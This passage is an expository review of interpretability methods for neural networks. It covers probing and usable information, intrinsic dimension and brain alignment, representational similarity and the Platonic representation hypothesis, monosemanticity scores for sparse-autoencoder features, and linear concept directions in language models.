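H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve given X. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

With a restricted V, computation can create usable information. Suppose two neurons, a and b, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property is that exactly one of them is active. No linear probe can do better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), their sum is 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe can recover the full 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers.

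This answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection, since layers with equal mutual information can differ in usable information. But the result depends on the choice of V. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. If a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Researchers still disagreed as of October 2026 about whether probes should be as simple or as powerful as possible, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

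Hewitt and colleagues also improved the way researchers compare a layer with a baseline. In their method, conditional probing, one probe receives the word embeddings and the layer together, and another receives the word embeddings with zeros in place of the layer. The difference between their scores measures what the layer adds. The usual method, which subtracts a probe's score on the word embeddings from its score on the layer, can miss this contribution. For example, if a layer contained information only about words whose part of speech depends on context, such as "love", it would score below the word embeddings and seem to add nothing, because such words are fairly rare.

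By the usual method, ELMo's layer 1 had 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the word embeddings, and layer 2 had 0.16 bits. Conditional probing gave 0.22 bits for layer 1 and 0.20 bits for layer 2. About half of layer 2's apparent disadvantage therefore came from losing information that the word embeddings already contained. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that depends on context lasted into much deeper layers than the usual method had suggested. Conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers for names and sentiment.

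### Where 58 properties of words are easiest to read

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, applied linear probes to a much wider range of properties, using 58 measures from psychology and linguistics. These include how often a word occurs, the age at which people learn it, how concrete it is and how pleasant its associations are. Most come from people's ratings or their performance in experiments. They tested ten language models, ranging from about 300 million to 32 billion parameters. Five were encoders, which read a whole text at once, and five were decoders, which process each token using only the text before it.

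A word has no single vector in these models, because its vector depends on the surrounding text. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three ways of obtaining one:

- giving the model the word alone;
- putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?";
- averaging its vectors over 50 sentences from the web.

For every layer, the researchers trained probes on samples of 4,000 words and measured R², the share of the variation in a property that a probe explains on new words. R² is a form of usable information for linear predictors. They subtracted the R² of probes trained on shuffled property values to get a selectivity score.

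Properties of a word's use, such as its frequency, were easiest to read in earlier layers, while concreteness, emotional associations and social meaning were easiest to read in later ones. To compare models, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated each property's average depth, weighting every layer by how far its selectivity exceeded that of the least selective layer. With vectors averaged over sentences, the order of the properties by average depth was similar across models, with rank correlations above 0.30 for every pair and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type.

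With either kind of context, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its peak through much of the network, so a property that peaks in a late layer can often be read from early layers too. Many of the properties are correlated. For example, people tend to learn common words young, so a probe for age of acquisition may partly measure word frequency.

The choice of vectors affected the results about as much as the choice of model. Adding context raised the median selectivity by 0.112, and selectivity rose for every property. Without context, the peaks were later and sharper, and their order varied more between models. A study that used only isolated words could therefore have placed the same properties in different layers.

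Tikhomirova and Wulff also report that the last layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. This finding depends partly on how they calculated selectivity, which is the R² for the real values minus the R² for shuffled values. The shuffled R² was always negative, as low as −0.58, because a probe that fits random values does worse on new words than predicting the average. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so a layer gains selectivity if its probes overfit more. In decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained only about 1% of the best layers by either selectivity or R² alone. In encoders, the share was 7% by selectivity but 30% by R² alone.

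### Intrinsic dimension and brain recordings

Researchers must choose in advance which properties to probe for, but they can measure a layer's intrinsic dimension without choosing any. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the layer's vectors vary locally. For example, points along a coiled wire lie in three-dimensional space but have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point can move only forwards or backwards along the wire.

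Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer's vectors from the distances between neighbouring vectors. In *d* dimensions, the number of neighbours within a small distance *r* grows roughly in proportion to *r*ᵈ. The distance needed to include twice as many neighbours is therefore about 2^(1/*d*) times as large, or double in one dimension but only 3.5% larger in 20. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peak intrinsic dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six models whose layers had 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

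Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, asked whether intrinsic dimension could explain why the middle layers of language models best predict brain activity. They studied six language models and three speech models. For the language models, they estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension from 10,000 random 20-word passages. The brain recordings came from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, and from nine people with electrodes on the surface of the brain who heard a 30-minute podcast. For each layer, they fitted linear models to predict the recordings from the network's activations, then measured how well the predictions correlated with held-out recordings.

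Across the layers of all the models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and fit to the brain was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for the electrodes. The layer that best predicted brain activity was usually the one with the highest dimension or a layer adjacent to it. The language models' fit to the brain peaked 40–70% of the way through, but their next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer, so it did not explain the pattern. Probes for semantic properties also did best near the peak in dimension, while probes for surface properties of the text did worse in later layers.

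The relationship did not hold in the smaller WavLM speech model, where the correlation for fMRI was −0.14, apparently because the model's fit to the brain came mostly from low-level properties of sound. Cheng and colleagues then trained one layer of this model to predict the fMRI recordings, which increased its fit to the brain, semantic content and intrinsic dimension. This shows that training for a better fit can increase semantic content. It does not show that semantic content causes the fit, although the paper's title suggests that it does.

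High dimension alone does not make a representation good at predicting brain activity. When Cheng and colleagues assigned random vectors to words and transformed them to raise their intrinsic dimension, the correlation with fMRI levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports a related pattern with image captions, in which two language models best predicted activity in the visual cortex just after their last high-dimensional phase.

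A peak in intrinsic dimension is only a rough guide to which layers hold semantic content. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found a peak in the middle layers of every model tested, but some models had a second peak near the end. Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the vectors vary in, not what those directions represent, so researchers still need probes to find which properties are easy to read at each peak.

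## Similarity between inputs, in whole layers and in single features

Researchers can also study a layer by measuring how similar its activations are for different inputs, which doesn't require choosing a property in advance. If the activations for a dog and a cat are close together and those for a car are far from both, the layer groups these things roughly as people do. Researchers can apply the same idea to a single feature, which may have a single meaning if it fires only on pictures that resemble one another.

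### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers can't match a layer's neurons one by one to people's similarity judgments, because the judgments have no corresponding units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares tables of similarities instead. Researchers calculate how similar the network's activation vectors are for every pair of inputs, make the same table from people's judgments, and correlate the two tables.

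For example, suppose a layer with two neurons has the activations (3, 1) for a brown dog, (3, 2) for a white cat and (0, 2) for a white car. Measured by the dot product, the similarity of the dog and the cat is 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. A second network responds mainly to colour, and its activations are (0, 2) for the dog and (3, 1) for both the cat and the car.

| Pair | People | First network | Second network |
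|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.9 | 11 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 0.1 | 4 | 10 |

The first network's column has a correlation of 0.95 with the people's column, and the second network's has a correlation of −0.60. The columns do not need to use the same scale. With only three pairs, a high correlation could easily arise by chance, so real studies use far more inputs.

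Rotating a layer's axes, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, leaves the dot product between any two inputs' activations unchanged. RSA based on dot products therefore gives the same result for the original layer and the rotated one. It can show that a layer as a whole groups inputs as people do, but not which units, if any, have particular meanings.

### The odd-one-out task

Many studies take their human similarity judgments from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants saw three objects at a time and picked the one least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports 4.7 million of these judgments from 12,340 people. The similarity of two objects is the probability that people pick the third object as the odd one out, averaged over many third objects.

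Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave the same task to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They ran 24,102 photographs of the same objects through the network and recorded the activations in the layer just before the output. For each set of three photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair's activations, treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar, and counted the remaining photograph as the network's choice of odd one out. They collected 20 million of these choices. In the example above, the odd one out would be the car for the first network and the dog for the second.

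They then looked for a short list of properties that could explain the choices. Each object *i* gets a list of weights wᵢ, one for each dimension, and the weights have to predict which pair stays together:

P(i and j stay together) = exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ · wₖ) + exp(wⱼ · wₖ)]

No weight can be negative, so a shared dimension can only make two objects more alike. The method also pushes most weights to zero. Mahner and colleagues started with 150 dimensions, dropped those that applied to almost no objects, and ended with 70 for the network and 68 for people. These dimensions captured 84% of the variation in the network's similarities and 83% of the variation in people's.

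Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture or unclear, without knowing whether it came from the network or from people. "Visual" dimensions described appearance, such as "round" or "green", and "semantic" ones described a kind of thing or something people know about it, such as "food-related". The experts agreed on 82% of their ratings, and a third rater decided the rest. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated in the network. Only five of the human dimensions and six of the network's were unclear.

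Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The instructions people received do not seem to explain the difference either. When the researchers told one group to attend to the object and another to attend to the whole image, the two groups agreed with each other about as much as people within one group did.

"Semantic" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Browne and Swift, who would also count a dimension for "green" because people recognise the category. The study found that VGG-16 sorts objects more by appearance, and less by kind, than people do, but this does not show that the network's dimensions are meaningless.

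### Same label, different contents

The similarity tables for VGG-16 and for people had an overall correlation of 0.55. To find where the two agreed, Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. The correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually across the rest.

Even well-matched pairs of dimensions differed in content. Both people and the network had a dimension for animals, but the network's gave very low values to some pictures of animals and high values to cages and mesh, possibly because photographs of animals often include cages. Standard checks had not exposed such problems. Heatmaps of the image regions that drove selected dimensions, and artificial images generated to maximise those dimensions, had both seemed to confirm the labels.

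They also measured which dimension decided each choice by deleting one dimension at a time and recalculating the probability. Suppose the dimensions are "animal", "vehicle" and "white", and the weights are (2, 0, 0) for the dog, (2, 0, 1) for the cat and (0, 2, 1) for the car. The dot products are 4 for dog and cat, 0 for dog and car, and 1 for cat and car, so the probability of pairing dog and cat is 94%. Deleting "animal" lowers it to 21%, while deleting "white" raises it slightly, to 96%, so "animal" decided the choice.

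Across 10 million sets of three objects, semantic dimensions most often determined people's choices, while visual or mixed dimensions most often determined the network's. In a sizeable share of cases, the network's choice matched people's but depended on different dimensions. A network's similarity judgments can therefore match people's even if the network doesn't represent the properties that people rely on.

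### Newer models on the same judgments

Models that learn from text have nearly the opposite weakness. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) predicted the THINGS judgments from a language model's representations with 52.4% accuracy. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the estimated maximum is 67.7% because people disagree with one another. The predictions failed most often when people had relied on colour, followed by texture and shape.

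Language models' similarity judgments may also differ from people's. In a few word triplets from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people grouped "cat" with "meow", while the models grouped it with "rat". People seemed to group words by association and the models by type, but the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few examples.

Current multimodal models, which process both images and text, still fall short. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) worked with three sizes of Qwen3-VL, from about 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. For each set of three objects, they used the same deletion method to find the dimension that had most influenced people's choice, and had a language model write a reason based on that dimension. They then trained Qwen3-VL to produce the reason followed by the choice.

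On 453,642 new sets, the trained models matched people's choices 56.2% to 57.0% of the time, which was better than before training but still about ten points below the estimated maximum. Model size made almost no difference, which fits a 2023 finding that training data and objective affect agreement with human judgments much more than scale does.

These percentages describe the models' answers. E and colleagues also used RSA to compare the models' activations with fMRI recordings of people viewing the same images. They measured the dissimilarity of two images as 1 minus the correlation between their activation vectors, did the same for the activity in each small region of the brain, and correlated the ranks of the two sets of values. They report that training improved the match. However, their brain map could show only improvements, because they replaced every decrease with a value near zero,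 reasoning that the decreases were tiny.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also use these tables to compare networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models become larger and more capable, their tables become more alike, even when some are trained on images and others on text. It proposes that the models are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

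Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the *k* most similar inputs according to each model and calculate the share that appears in both lists. If two lists of ten have three inputs in common, the score is 0.3, and the overall score is the average over all inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A picture of a dog then scores high if the pictures most similar to it in the vision model have the captions most similar to its caption in the language model.

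Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

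They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. Some models learn by distinguishing inputs that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, this training makes the similarity of two inputs *a* and *b* approach, up to a constant,

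K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If dogs and leashes each appear 10% of the time and appear together 5% of the time, K is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If they were unrelated, they would appear together 1% of the time and K would be 0. Pictures and captions of the same events have the same probabilities, so a vision model and a language model would end up with the same table.

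Real pictures and captions do not contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of the experience of watching one. Language and vision models were more similar when the captions were more detailed, as one would expect from their argument.

### Correcting for chance

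Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance alone. One reason is width. Wider layers have more dimensions, and more of these will correlate by accident across a limited set of inputs. If two layers with d₁ and d₂ dimensions produce unrelated random vectors of unit variance for *n* inputs, the sum of the squared covariances between their dimensions is on average

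d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

For scores that compare whole similarity tables, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score expected by chance therefore rises with the number of dimensions. The nearest-neighbour score mostly avoids this problem because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, however wide the layers are. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer models produces 144 scores, any of which could be high by chance, while comparing two 48-layer models produces 2,304.

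Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, recalculate everything, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat this many times. They then find the value τ that only 5% of the results exceed, and rescale the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Suppose two wide models score 0.50 and shuffling gives τ = 0.40, while two narrow models score 0.30 and shuffling gives τ = 0.10. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.22, so the narrow models are more alike than the wide ones.

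They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language models' ability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that the models' overall similarity structures converge. The models also did not agree on the distances between neighbours. The correction weakens the case for overall convergence but does not refute it, because a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. Landau and Keren point out that even full convergence would not settle what the models represent.

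### What vision models have in common

A convergence score does not show which properties models agree on. To find them, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 22,248 THINGS photographs to build a similarity table for each of 162 vision models (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*). They split each table into 50 dimensions with no negative weights and matched these with the dimensions of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches, corrected for chance. The highest value was 0.54, while repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave about 0.84.

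People online then labelled 1,059 of the dimensions by judging whether the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each one shared a kind of object, an appearance, both or neither. The label was "neither" 78% of the time for the least universal dimensions, but only 4% of the time for the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% showed a shared kind of object, with or without a shared appearance.

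Universality clearly separates trained networks from untrained ones, unlike the average description scores that Heap and colleagues tested. Dimensions from untrained vision networks scored close to the minimum for universality.

Neither a model's size nor its performance explained how universal its dimensions were, which fits poorly with the idea that more capable models converge. The dimensions specific to one model also contributed as much to that model's similarity table as the universal ones did, so by this measure the part of the structure that people can interpret is no more important than the rest.

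### Scoring a single feature

To judge a single unit, researchers can compare the inputs that activate it. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a monosemanticity score based on this idea. They rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and use a separate vision model, DINOv2, to measure how similar each pair of images is. The score is the average similarity, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

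MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations on images *n* and *m*, sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images, and both sums run over all pairs of different images.

For example, a unit has an activation of 1 on each of two parrots and 0.2 on a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The weights of the three pairs are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 1.4, or about 0.67. If the ruler activated the unit as strongly as the parrots do, the score would fall to 0.37.

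The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a rarely active feature would always score close to 0, which does not fit the reported scores of up to 1.00. The weighted average above matches both those scores and the paper's description in words.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP. Some SAE features scored close to 1, but most scored far lower, and the average depended heavily on how many features the SAE could use for each image:

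| Features per image | Average score | Share of the layer's variation the SAE reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

The SAE with the most coherent features thus captured the least of what the layer contains.

CLIP's own neurons all scored about 0.01, with a standard deviation of less than 0.001, probably because they are rarely inactive. After rescaling, almost every image has a moderate weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of any two images. When the team measured similarity with a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, the same neurons' average score rose to 0.48. The low scores are therefore not strong evidence that the neurons are polysemantic. They show that a neuron responds to many images, but give little information about whether the images that activate it most strongly belong together.

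### Forced-choice tests with people

Pach and colleagues checked their score against human judgment in a forced-choice test. Participants saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, and chose the grid whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. A forced choice has a known chance level, here 50%, and does not require people to name the shared property or agree on a rating scale. The test had 1,000 questions with three answers each, from 71 people in total.

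The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but it exceeded 90% for the largest differences. The score can therefore separate very coherent units from very incoherent ones, but it cannot rank units with similar scores.

Like other checks based on top images, this one could not show what else activates the unit. Participants also judged only whether the images were alike. A more demanding test would show people a unit's top images and ask which of two new images also activates it, because answering correctly would require working out what the unit responds to.

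### The Tversky score

One weakness of the monosemanticity score is that it needs a second network to judge similarity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between pairs of images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. A score of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with one network and no better than average with another.

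They propose a score that uses only the SAE itself. It treats each image as the set of SAE features that are active on it, where "active" means above the feature's average activation during training. It then compares two images with a formula that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 for human similarity judgments:

T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

A ∩ B contains the features active on both images, A \ B those active only on the first, and B \ A those active only on the second. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes T the number of shared features divided by the number active on either image. This is the same calculation as IoU in network dissection. A feature's score is the average of T over pairs of images that activate it.

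Suppose a "wings" feature is active on three images, and the SAE describes them as follows:

- first bird: {wings, beak, feathers}
- second bird: {wings, beak, sky}
- aeroplane: {wings, runway}

The two birds share two features out of four, so T is 0.5. Each bird shares only "wings" with the aeroplane, out of four features, so T is 0.25 for both pairs. The score is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.33.

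To validate the score, Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of the three networks. Depending on the SAE, the correlation between the Tversky score and the monosemanticity score across features ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The correlation varied most for CLIP, where the average similarity of images is highest. They did not test the score against people's judgments.

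They also tested whether SAEs with higher scores make it easier to delete a concept. For each SAE, they trained a probe to recognise 100 kinds of object from the SAE's features. They then set the features most important for one kind to zero and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that kind fell. With one deleted feature, the correlation between an SAE's average Tversky score and the fall in accuracy was 0.78 for CLIP and 0.84 for DINOv3. For the monosemanticity score, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.88. With 16 or more deleted features, neither score correlated significantly with the fall in accuracy for CLIP.

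The number of features an SAE can use for each image may explain part of this result. If an image has only ten active features, a probe depends more on each one, so deleting one does more damage regardless of what that feature means. SAEs that used few features also tended to have higher Tversky scores. Because the deletion affected only the probe, the experiment does not show whether the original network uses these features.

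### Why a coherent set does not identify a concept

A feature can get a low score on either measure because its single meaning is broad, not because it has several meanings. The "wings" feature in the example responds to one concept, but it would score higher if it did not respond to aeroplanes. Pach and colleagues found a similar pattern in an SAE that was trained on wildlife photographs and arranged its features in five nested groups. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, whose features tended to respond to narrower biological categories.

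A high score is ambiguous too. One of the highest-scoring features that Pach and colleagues present (0.9) fires on close-up pictures of koalas. These pictures may also share grey fur, a round face, a eucalyptus tree and a blurred background, and a feature for any of these could have the same top images and the same score. The Tversky score has this problem by design, because it is higher when a feature fires alongside the same other features each time. A "beak" feature and a "feathers" feature that fire on the same birds would get identical scores.

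Neither score penalises a feature for missing examples of a concept. A feature that fires on only ten nearly identical koala pictures out of a thousand would look more coherent than one that fires on all thousand, because the ten pictures vary less. In Anthropic's terms, the first feature's sensitivity to "koala" would be only 1%.

To find out which of the images' shared properties the feature responds to, researchers need images that have some of those properties but not others, such as a koala on a tiled floor, a eucalyptus tree with no koala in it, or another grey animal in close-up.

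## Concept vectors and word taxonomies

Researchers can isolate a concept by comparing inputs that differ only in that concept. Such photographs are hard to find, but every vocabulary contains word pairs that come close, such as "king" and "queen". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses such pairs to define what it means for a concept to have a direction. Later work extended the definition to taxonomies, in which a bird is a kind of animal and an animal is a kind of organism.

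### Directions from pairs of words

A language model turns the text *x* it has read so far into a context vector λ(x), the output of its last layer at the last token. It also has an output vector γ(y) for each token *y* in its vocabulary. The probability that *y* comes next depends on the dot product of the two:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change on its own. For example, changing the concept "male ⇒ female" turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary regardless of the other's value. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "English ⇒ French" and "English ⇒ Russian" are not separable, because no word can become French and Russian at once.

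A concept has a direction if the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point the same way, whatever their lengths. The formula for the probabilities then gives

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The direction therefore works as a linear probe on the context vector, predicting whether a text about a monarch calls for "queen" or "king". A trained probe can also pick up properties that only correlate with the concept. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, a probe for French might partly detect "male", while the difference between "king" and "roi" would not include sex.

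One pair of words is not enough to identify a concept. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the change from "king" to "queen" could also be a change from words starting with *k* to words starting with *q*, or from one playing card to the next lower one. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem, since "man" and "woman" don't differ in either of those ways. Any difference that all the pairs share would remain in the averaged direction.

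### Why the angles need a special inner product

Researchers often compare concepts by the angle between their directions, but training does not determine that angle. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Doubling the first entry of every output vector and halving the first entry of every context vector leaves all the dot products between context and output vectors unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the two directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Elhage and colleagues made the same point about the axes of word embeddings.

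Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement, that causally separable concepts should be at right angles. An inner product (a rule for calculating dot products, and so angles) that meets this requirement is a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is uncorrelated with its value for any separable concept. Whether a word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

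⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this formula is equivalent to first whitening the vectors, which means rescaling the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. In the whitened space, the direction that reads a concept from the context is also the one that changes it. Adding the "male ⇒ female" vector to the context should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting whether the next word has a capital letter.

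The assumption does not determine a unique choice, because it leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set these numbers to 1 without a principle for doing so. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Ordinary angles sometimes reflect meaning anyway. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes this to gradient descent, which tends to place independent concepts almost at right angles in the paper's model of training.

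Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The concepts included verb endings, plurals, countries and their capitals, and four pairs of languages. For each concept, the researchers estimated a direction from all but one of its word pairs and checked how well the remaining pair lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did. The exception was "thing ⇒ part", perhaps because different objects have such different parts.

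The directions also worked as probes and interventions. The "French ⇒ Spanish" direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while "male ⇒ female" did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As the researchers added more of the "male ⇒ female" vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five.

### Categories as vectors with a length

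Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, "dog" has no non-animal counterpart in the way that "king" has the female counterpart "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the vector for a category such as "animal" by its intended effect. Adding the vector to the context should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals or dogs over cats. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and something narrower.

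If g(y) is the whitened output vector of word *y*, adding a vector ℓ to the context changes the log-odds between two words by

ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

"Dog", "cat" and every other animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. All other words must also share one value, which the researchers can set to zero by moving the origin. This gives the vector a natural length, and they scale it so that every animal word projects onto its tip.

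In a two-dimensional example, all bird words might be at (1, 1), all mammal words at (1, −1) and all plant words at (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is then (1, 0), for "bird" (1, 1) and for "mammal" (1, −1). Adding the animal vector raises the log-odds of a bird word against a plant word by 1 and leaves the odds of a bird word against a mammal word unchanged. The bird vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement, (0, 1).

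Park and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If exact vectors exist, a parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between its own vector and any child's, and to the difference between any two of its children's vectors. They represent a set of sibling categories as the shape with the siblings' vectors at its corners. For natural sets of categories, this shape is a simplex: a line segment for two siblings, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

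### The test on WordNet

The main test used WordNet, a database in which people have arranged English words into entries, each a set of synonyms, linked by "is-a" relations. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) reports that WordNet contains 82,115 nouns in chains of up to 20 steps, and that 2,213 noun entries have more than one parent, so it is not a perfect tree. Park and colleagues counted a word as belonging to an entry if it appeared in that entry or any below it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They kept the 593 noun entries and 364 verb entries that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B.

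The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts a projection of 1 for these held-out words and 0 for random words, and the average projections were close to these values. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the projections of the held-out words fell to about 0. Gemma's vector for "animal" therefore also applies to animal words that weren't used to estimate it.

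They then calculated what adding a parent contrast does to the odds between words:

| Added vector | Change in log-odds for the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change in log-odds for the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

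The averages match the theory well. But the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across pairs of words, and a change of 1.22 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4, so adding "animal" often favours a particular mammal over a particular reptile, or the reverse. The changes depend only on the output vectors, so they are the same in every context. They show what would happen if the context vector moved this way, but not whether the model's earlier layers ever move it this way.

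The method also covers only the last layer, because whitening relies on the output vectors, and only words that are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits by learning a linear map from a child concept's representation in an earlier layer to its parent's in a later one, for example from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player". The paper treats recovering and steering such relations as weaker evidence than showing that an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy.

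### Made-up categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* counters that right angles and simplices turn up almost everywhere in such a space. It reports that five nonsense categories filled with random objects also formed a simplex when run through the original code. So did animal categories when the output vectors were random numbers from an untrained model.

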